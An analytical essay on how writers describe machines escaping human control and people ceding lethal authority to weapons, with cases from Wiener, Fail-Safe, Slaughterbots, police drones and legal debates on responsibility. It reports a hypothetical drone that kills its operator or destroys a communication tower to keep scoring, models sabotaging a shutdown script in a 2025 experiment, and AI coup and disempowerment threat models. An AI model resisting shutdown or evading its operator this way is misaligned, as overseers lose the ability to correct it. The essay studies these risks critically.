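In its poll, Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so the results don't show what people think of a weapon that needs approval from someone who barely checks what they are approving.

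## Writers who describe machines escaping control

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a new kind of anti-aircraft gun. Bynum explains in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that this work led Wiener and his colleagues to found cybernetics, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. By 1960 Wiener worried that people would not be able to correct their machines in time.

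Novelists, film-makers, campaigners and researchers have since described many ways people could lose control of machines that use force. In most of these accounts, people fail to correct the machine because of problems such as a lack of time, a broken radio or a choice someone made years earlier, not because the machine resists.

### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines could escape human control, although many people at the time believed that humans would always control what they had made. He pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, a draughts-playing computer could already beat its programmer.

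Wiener argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it went about it, so criticism comes too late to help. An off switch doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the operator may not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his limbs.

Wiener also argued that machines could carry out instructions as literally as the paw grants wishes in the story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He thought that if people can't interfere after starting a machine, they need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

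He applied both arguments to nuclear war. A machine that learned when to launch missiles could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

These ideas are still common. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how much Wiener's essay overlaps with later discussions of AI risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* applies the argument about speed to today's military systems.

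### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known draughts program, which had learned to beat him, but he drew the opposite conclusion to Wiener's. In his reply, published in *Science* in September 1960, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that unless it malfunctions, it carries out its programmer's intentions, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules. Today in Science History reprints the main passage in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*.

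Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also noted that Wiener had once thought the only danger from machines was human stupidity built into hardware.

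Samuel was right that the weapons in the documented cases had no will of their own, including the Patriot missile system that destroyed friendly aircraft. The South African gun that killed nine soldiers in 2007 seems to have malfunctioned in the way he described. His view also fits the spring-gun cases, in which judges readily held the owner responsible.

Samuel's idea of a "subsidiary intention" is hard to apply to the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The Tornado matched the software's target profile for a missile, so by his reasoning its destruction followed from the programmers' intentions, although none of them would have wanted it. Calling this an intention doesn't help anyone prevent the next accident. Wiener's account is more useful because the target profile was a poor imitation of the real purpose, and the crew had little information and about a minute to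 notice the difference.

Samuel's argument is even weaker for language models, because they learn from huge amounts of text and programmers don't write most of their rules. Payne's simulated nuclear crises are a lot like Wiener's war game example, because every game had to have a winner and a loser.

Wiener's argument about speed explains fewer cases than it might seem to. The crew of USS Vincennes had correct data but shot down an airliner because they believed a sailor who misreported it. The Israeli officers who quickly checked Lavender's names did not have to keep up with a machine, and the army could have given them more time.

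Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than they thought. Samuel denied that machines have purposes of their own, but Wiener's main arguments don't require them to. A machine without a will can still do terrible damage if it acts quickly on a badly stated goal. Wiener's essay relies on machines having something like purposes only when it compares intelligent machines to clever slaves, who may end up directing their masters because nobody can be both fully intelligent and fully obedient.

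### *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*

*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that became a film in 1964, set a pattern that later writers have often followed. In the story, an equipment fault sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow, and Soviet jamming keeps the crews from checking it. By the time the president reaches them by radio, they have passed the point after which they must ignore spoken commands, because an enemy could imitate his voice. One bomber gets through, and the president has New York destroyed to convince the Soviets that the attack was an accident.

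The machine makes only the first mistake. After that, well-trained people who are following a sensible precaution refuse to turn back.

In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a mad general, not a malfunction, starts the attack on the Soviet Union. The Soviets have built a doomsday machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks their country or tries to switch the machine off. Its designers removed human choice because an enemy might doubt that a person would retaliate. Soviet engineers followed the same reasoning when they designed a fully automatic version of Perimeter, which they may never have put into use.

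In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) placed such fears in a much older tradition that includes Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. In the apprentice's tale, which Wiener also used, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop.

In the real event closest to *Fail-Safe*, which ended better, the Soviet rocket forces sent a preliminary command by mistake, and all but one missile division recognised the error. The loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003 is closer to how the trouble starts in *Fail-Safe*, because a false missile track and a badly worded order led to a launch that nobody intended.

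### DeLanda's robot historian and *Losing Humanity*

In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), the philosopher Manuel DeLanda imagined a robot of the future writing the history of its own kind. The robot might take little interest in individual inventors, and treat humans much as we treat the insects that pollinate flowers, as creatures that helped another species to reproduce. DeLanda also thought that armies wanted to take people out of the loop, and that the line between machines that advise and machines that act was blurring.

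The practical point has held up well. Lavender officially only advised, but an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name leaves most of the decision to the software. The robot historian is less reliable, because it makes the change look like something machines do to people. In the Patriot's case, the US Army chose to rely on the automatic mode and to cut training. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes a large speculative literature on military AI, both utopian and dystopian. It focuses instead on the institutions that use the technology, an approach that suits the documented cases better.

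*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published in 2012, makes a legal and moral argument, though its title suggests a machine revolt. It said that robots would lack the compassion and judgement needed to protect civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for what they did. It called for a ban on such weapons before they existed. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was formally on the loop, with the power to veto its actions, but supervised it too little for the veto to mean anything. A Patriot system whose crew had one minute to use that veto might fit this definition.

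The report cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. If the accounts of the drone test near Bakhmut are accurate, drones that chose human targets arrived about 12 years after the report. But the Harpy was already choosing radars to attack long before 2012, so the accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on what counts as fully autonomous.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

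In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute video. In the film, a company presents a tiny drone that recognises a person's face, flies to their head and sets off an explosive. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film at the UN talks in Geneva that month.

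Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, called the film *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He doubted its assumptions that governments would mass-produce such weapons, that nobody would find a good defence, and that terrorists could obtain large numbers of the drones and coordinate an attack.

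Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal. According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that countries may have good reasons to build large drone armies, that small drones are hard to stop, and that terrorists could get hold of them. In his final reply, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what was technically possible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react.

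Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophes, tried to estimate the worst case for drones. At $30 each, one drone for every person on Earth would cost about $300 billion, before the cost of delivering them. He concluded that drones could threaten human survival only if they became much cheaper, could travel over 1,000 kilometres and could get past defences, and if a major war or arms race led someone to build billions of them. He put the chance of drones causing human extinction at roughly 1 per cent. That figure is a guess, but his list of conditions helps show what would have to change for drones to become such a threat.

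Events since 2017 have partly supported each side. Russia and Ukraine have mass-produced cheap explosive drones, which makes Scharre's first doubt look too optimistic. But people steer most of these drones, and none of the documented attacks involved a swarm that used facial recognition to hunt people.

The film isn't really about machines that escape control, because the drones do exactly what the attackers want. The government has lost control of the weapons, as it would if someone stole a crate of rifles, so improved off switches would not help.

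### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to Robinson and Bridgewater's report for the society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites.

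In Hamilton's description, quoted by DroneXL (2023), the drone got points for destroying missile sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to, so "it killed the operator". Trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* gives the ending, in which the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using to hold it back.

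None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way. "We've never run that experiment," he said in a statement reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, but he added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

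### Why the story was believable

An example with invented scores shows why Hamilton's argument makes sense. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would forbid attacks on three of them.

| What the drone does | Original scoring | With a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | With points only for approved strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
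| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty blocks one way of avoiding the operator's orders but leaves the other open. This is Wiener's problem of purpose, because the designers wanted the drone to destroy the sites that the operator approved but gave it points for destroying any site.

Giving points only for approved strikes removes the reason to attack the operator or the tower, but the drone might then score better by showing the operator misleading pictures. A lock that prevents firing without approval would also help, because a dead operator can't approve anything. North Dakota's 2025 rule that a police weapon "cannot be activated autonomously" works similarly.

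The story also requires a drone that could learn that its operator's messages were reducing its score and that destroying a tower would stop them. The simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could attack. A Phalanx gun or a Harpy could not do anything like this, because neither has any representation of its operator.

The scenario probably spread both because it was plausible and because of how it was first reported. It came from a named officer with a relevant job, and "simulated test" sounds like something that happened. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* points out that the society's report put the passage under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", after the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* then presented it as a real test. Some outlets later corrected the record. Jalopnik's *Colonel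 "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* acknowledged that the site had repeated the original claim, and reprinted the passage beside the retraction.

### Police drones in writing on AI risk

Armed police drones seem to be a fairly rare example in research on AI risk. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort dozens of possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and whether the cause is human error, human malice or the AI itself. These disasters include swarms of killer drones, a mistaken command to a robot army, and drones that a government uses to suppress dissent. But their reference list contains nothing on North Dakota or armed police drones.

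*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) imagines police sending a drone into an abandoned building where people are playing a game with toy guns. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man, mistakes her toy rifle for a real one and fires a Taser at her. The paper adds that human officers made the same mistake in Sweden, where they killed a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun. The imagined drone doesn't escape from the police, who lost control of it earlier, when they let it fire by itself.

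Other writers on AI risk have relied on military cases. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote that fully autonomous drones were probably first used in Libya in March 2020. The UN report behind this claim doesn't establish it. Their wider argument about an arms race doesn't depend on that attack, but a reader could easily come away thinking that the first autonomous killing was nearly an established fact.

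### From a permissive law to a machine with authority

North Dakota made headlines in August 2015 for allowing police to arm drones. Several other things would have to happen before a machine had authority over people.

1. A police department buys a weapon and fits it to a drone.
2. The drone has software that can pick out a person and fire.
3. The department lets the software do this without an officer's decision.

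The 2015 law didn't prohibit any of these steps for a Taser, but it didn't cause them, and no department in the state is known to have taken even the first. Most other states also had no ban on Taser drones, so the same inference would apply to most of the country.

The mistake is easy to make because the word "drone" doesn't specify whether a machine makes its own decisions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI, defines drones as flying robots that "may or may not have autonomous decision-making features". The World Economic Forum (2016) complained that people commonly confuse platforms such as drones with the weapons they carry. North Dakota's headlines also confused drones that carry weapons with drones that decide when to use them.

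North Dakota's 2015 law didn't rule out a Taser drone that chose its own targets. That was a good reason to write a rule, as the state did in 2025, but it isn't evidence that anyone had let a machine make such a decision.

### Whether any machine resisted correction

The table compares the main accounts with the record of real cases.

| Account | What prevents correction | Closest documented case |
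|---|---|---|
| Wiener's essay | Too little time and information | The Tornado shootdown, 2003 |
| *Fail-Safe* | Jamming, then crews who obey their training | The F/A-18 shootdown, 2003, in part |
| *Dr. Strangelove* | A machine that its designers made impossible to stop | Perimeter's automatic version, if anyone ever switched it on |
| *Slaughterbots* | The users want the killing | None on this scale |
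| Hamilton's drone | The machine attacks its operator | None |

Hamilton's story is the only case in which the machine acts against the person trying to correct it. Nobody could recall the real drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia because people had sent them out without a communications link. Scharre made a similar point in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, where he said that some human is always involved and that autonomy changes where that involvement occurs.

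This record is weaker evidence about future machines than it may seem, because mines, Phalanx guns and Patriots had no means of resisting correction. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that a more capable system would have a reason to resist. An AI with a large, open-ended goal needs to keep running to achieve it. Its owners could switch it off, and governments or rival AIs could interfere, so it would seek the means to defeat all of them, even if its goal was benevolent. They regret that AI safety researchers now find comparisons with Skynet embarrassing, because they think this has led people to underestimate the danger of powerful military AI that can't improve itself.

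Their argument depends on the AI having a goal with no natural end and being able to plan around people, and a drone that searches one valley for ten minutes has neither. Specialists mostly treat loss of control as something to prepare for. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses "future loss of control" threats, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Hamilton's drone would be a small example of the sudden kind.

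There is some experimental evidence that AI can resist correction. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research told language models that a script would shut down their computer while they worked on maths problems. Some models sabotaged the script, and one sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. These models had no weapons, and the researchers had set up the conflict deliberately. But the models could work out what would interrupt their task and how to prevent it. Hamilton's drone needed that ability, and no weapon in the documented cases is known to have had it.

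## Writers who describe people giving control away

In most of the documented cases, people deliberately gave a machine its authority. The US Army left Patriot batteries in automatic mode, and a Ukrainian company sent out drones that nobody could recall. Writers who start from such decisions disagree about whether people lose someone to blame, a clear view of who decided, or the chance that a soldier will refuse an order. One roboticist thinks civilians could benefit from these decisions.

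### Whom to blame for a machine's war crime

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for attackers. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument runs as follows:

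1. A war can be just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, nobody can fairly hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow's first premise is about respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

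Most of the paper defends the second premise. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and they can't predict everything a machine will do once it learns from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Blaming the commander seems more reasonable, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander is punished for a choice the commander did not control.

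The machine is the only remaining candidate for blame. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the guilty party suffer in a way that could move others to pity. If a machine could suffer like that, destroying it would be as serious as killing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

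Sparrow compares machines that decide on force to child soldiers. A child soldier chooses whom to shoot, so the officer in charge is not fully in control, but the child is too young to be blamed.

### Command responsibility and blank cheques

One reply is that the law can already deal with this. Under command responsibility, courts can convict commanders for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that our moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects the idea that these weapons are morally problematic in principle.

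Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. Judging the commander's own decision to launch would be simpler.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high rank would agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon did. This deals with part of the fairness problem, because the person has volunteered. But it only partly meets Sparrow's demand on behalf of the relatives, who would learn who was taking the blame but not why anyone had died.

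Blame for a killing is also different from blame for taking a risk. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers once in 10,000 missions. If a commander launches it anyway and it attacks such soldiers, the commander must justify taking that risk, despite not having ordered a murder. If thousands of tests had shown no such attack, perhaps nobody would be to blame. Sparrow accepts that ordinary accidents can also leave nobody to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* do so, so his argument depends on unforeseeable crimes being common.

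The reported test near Bakhmut in about 2024 does not fit Sparrow's argument well. If one of the drones had killed a medic, it would have been easy to blame the people who sent out weapons that attacked whatever they found. Sparrow would probably agree, since he thinks weapons with this limited kind of autonomy raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A responsibility gap requires a more capable machine than the ones in the documented cases, one that people have good reason to trust and that then does something terrible.

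### Blame that lands on the operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish examines whom people blame when automated systems fail, whereas Sparrow asks whom it would be fair to blame. Automation moves control from operators to software, designers and managers, but regulators and reporters still look for a mistake by the nearest person. Operators therefore take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish calls them moral crumple zones because they protect the machine's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects its driver.

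Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No gauge showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

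In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had begun to replace the tubes on this type of aircraft, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

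Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original emergency braking was disabled while the software was driving. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking down just before the crash, so some of the blame was deserved.

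Operators don't always take the blame. After a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the problem before the public heard of it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

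The false gun alert at Kenwood High School partly fits her account. The school district said the technology had worked and promised to remind staff of the procedure. This response treats the staff as the faulty part, although nothing in the system ensured that the principal knew the alert had been cancelled. But the principal could have checked before calling for help, and so had more control than the Air France pilots. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shootdown is a better example.

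The Vincennes inquiry is a counterexample because it found no culpable conduct by US Navy personnel. Armed forces sometimes protect their operators as well as their machines, perhaps more readily when the victims are foreigners.

Elish's cases also suggest a danger in blank-cheque responsibility, where someone agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever a machine does. A general who accepts it has a reason to insist on better testing. But if armies pass the form down to a lieutenant who can't refuse to sign it, the lieutenant becomes a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

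### Who set the conditions

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent 20 years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thinks the word "autonomous" is part of the problem. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing paper for the UN talks, she compares how people and machines follow rules. A soldier can judge how a vague rule applies to the situation, but a machine can't, so its designers must specify exactly when it should act.

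If that is right, people have already made the main decisions before the machine starts. Calling the machine autonomous draws attention away from those people, so anyone who wants to know who decided should ask who set the conditions. Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, therefore treat autonomy as something that a whole arrangement of people and equipment makes possible, not as a property of one device.

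Suchman borrows a distinction between correct and reliable software from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised American plans in the 1980s to build an automated shield against nuclear missiles. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires. To be reliable, it must also cope with the conditions in which people use it, and simulated tests can't guarantee that it will. An engineer who reports that a weapon "worked as designed" has established only that it was correct in this sense.

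The program that US immigration officers used to assess detainees is a good test of her argument. Officials had removed its option to recommend release, but someone who knew only that "the system recommended detention" might imagine that a computer had weighed up a person's life. Asking who set the conditions leads to the heads of the agency.

Tracing responsibility won't always lead to someone who deserves punishment. Programmers wrote the code, officials approved it and officers signed the orders, and each of them could blame the others. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the "problem of many hands". Sparrow worries that nobody is responsible, but the difficulty here is that many people are each slightly responsible.

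Suchman's argument in the 2016 paper that no program could recognise a civilian has aged less well. Her reason was that the law of war has no definition precise enough to turn into code. A 1977 treaty defines a civilian, in effect, as someone who is not a combatant. But software that learns from examples doesn't need a written definition, and neither does a soldier. Recognising a civilian is still difficult in practice, because a person's status may depend on what they are doing or intend to do, which a camera may not be able to see.

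In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), Suchman asks who controls the decision to go to war. In early 2003, Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which the United States asked for help spying on UN delegates, whose support it wanted for an invasion of Iraq. The invasion went ahead despite the leak and huge protests. Suchman argues that human control should include democratic control over whether to fight, and raises the possibility of refusing to use a weapon at all in an illegal war. Her argument is too broad to serve as a rule for designing weapons, but careful control of each missile would not have made the invasion lawful.

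### Whether machines could obey the law of war better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that critics of these weapons expect too much of soldiers. The argument in Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* can be set out like this:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or eager for revenge.
2. A machine does not need to have emotions or to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target.
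3. Machines may therefore come to obey the law better than soldiers do, and kill fewer civilians.

He adds that machines could have better sensors, combine information faster and report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

For the first premise, he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. Some 17 per cent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

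These figures are disturbing, but the conclusion also requires a machine that can recognise lawful targets at least as well as a soldier. A machine without fear or anger will still kill a farmer if it misidentifies him as a fighter. Arkin lists target recognition among the "daunting problems" still to solve, and he had tested his own prototype only in simulation. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards. But he wrote that if the weapons came to outperform soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them.

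The case he cites, USS Vincennes, supports him fairly well. One sailor, expecting an attack, apparently misread the data, a mistake software would not have made. But software might still have fired, because it would have followed the same orders to presume that aircraft from Iran were hostile.

Showing that machines do better than soldiers would take a lot of evidence. If soldiers attacked the wrong target in 1 per cent of engagements and a new machine did so in 0.5 per cent, researchers would need about 4,700 comparable engagements for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also need to know who the dead were, which armies often don't try to find out.

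A drone pilot in another country is in no physical danger and can wait before firing, so remote control already offers one of the main benefits Arkin hopes for. He replies that remote operators have committed abuses as well, and that distance can make killing feel unreal. This is a reasonable point, but it means a fair test would compare autonomous drones with well-supervised pilots, not with exhausted infantrymen.

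### The objection from dignity

Christof Heyns wrote in his UN *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that robots should perhaps never have the power of life and death over human beings. His reason, as quoted in a summary by Stop Killer Robots (2013), is that machines lack "morality and mortality". He argued that if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill someone, no level of technical competence can make it right.

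He argues that anyone who kills a person owes that person some thought. A machine can't give it, so in his view killing by machine wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the UN Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

But much ordinary killing in war would fail the same test. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, based a related objection to autonomous weapons on respect for enemy soldiers. A published response, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that autonomous weapons do not really differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept.

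Lavender is a problem for the dignity argument because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has hardly reflected on the person's life. If the argument depends on reflection, human approval alone is not enough. Heyns's principle would then rule out hurried approvals as well as autonomous drones, which makes it more consistent but much harder for an army to accept.

Heyns's principle could also lead to more deaths. If autonomous weapons killed 50 civilians in a war where soldiers would have killed 100, the principle would still rule out the weapons. People living near the front might reasonably prefer the weapon that was less likely to kill them. The principle is more persuasive for policing, where officers usually know which person they are dealing with and can often wait.

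### Soldiers who refuse

Fear and anger lead some soldiers to commit crimes, but pity and conscience lead others to disobey criminal orders. A machine without emotions would lack both kinds of motive. Several writers see this as a political danger:

1. Rulers need soldiers and police to enforce their orders.
2. Soldiers and police may refuse, so rulers have to be careful about what they order.
3. Machines could do the same work, and would not refuse unless someone had built them to.
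4. Rulers with enough machines could therefore give orders that they would not otherwise dare to give.

History offers some support for the second premise. In March 1917 troops in Petrograd fired on demonstrators. But the next day a regiment mutinied, others joined it, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

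A soldier's refusal can also fail to prevent violence. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. He went to prison, other officers took over, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Disobedient soldiers can also be dangerous, since most military coups begin with officers who turn against their government.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without a coup or a machine revolt, through steps that may each seem sensible to whoever takes them. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and so does people's bargaining power. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has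 less reason to listen to voters, and one with automated police has less reason to fear protests.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a quicker route. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, but advanced AI could do their work for a small group or even one leader. The three main dangers they identify are AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that someone has built in, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. They recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control the best systems alone.

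Some readers of Kulveit and colleagues' argument on the forum LessWrong objected that people whose AI systems served them faithfully could ask those systems to warn them and protect their interests. This is a serious objection to the idea of a gradual loss of control, because people would have time to notice and respond. It is weaker for coups, where the most capable AI systems would be serving the plotters. The arguments in both works also depend on machines being able to replace most of an army or a civil service, while the armed police robots in the documented cases mostly need a human pilot.

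Even remote control could weaken the check if it reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Suppose an illegal order requires 20 officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If two drone pilots can do the same job, the chance that both obey is 81 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since real officers influence one another, but a ruler would also find it easier to select two loyal pilots than 20 loyal officers.

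Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is the documented case closest to this argument. The choice between a version with duty officers and a fully automatic one was about whether to keep people who could refuse to launch, though neither version had anything to do with controlling the Soviet population.

One possible remedy is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, though Arkin notes that armies may be reluctant to allow this. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a related case, in which a supplier, rather than a machine or a soldier, refused to accept certain uses. A machine can refuse to fire without resisting anyone who tries to switch it off, though machines that refuse orders may sound like the ones people fear will escape. A weapon that stops whenever an order is doubtful or contact is lost would be less likely to carry out unlawful orders or escape human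 control, but an enemy might learn to exploit this.

### Five explanations compared

One case may fit several of these explanations. The table includes the older idea, from Norbert Wiener and others, that machines may escape control.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Case that fits best | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Machines act too fast for people to correct them, or resist correction | Language models that sabotaged a shutdown script in a 2025 experiment | Limited goals, and an off switch that the machine can't block |
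| Delegation | The harm follows from conditions that people set earlier | The US immigration program that could not recommend release | Record who sets target profiles, thresholds and search areas, and hold them to account |
| Displaced blame | Operators take the blame, and the design stays the same | The F/A-18 shootdown, 2003 | Investigate designers and commanders too, and give operators enough time and training to intervene |
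| Lost power to refuse | Leaders give orders that people would have refused | Perimeter's automatic version, which may never have been in use | Keep people in key posts, and build machines that refuse unlawful orders |
| No loss | Machines make fewer unlawful attacks than people do | USS Vincennes, where the computer's data were right and the crew were wrong | Compare machines with well-supervised people, and use them only where they do better |
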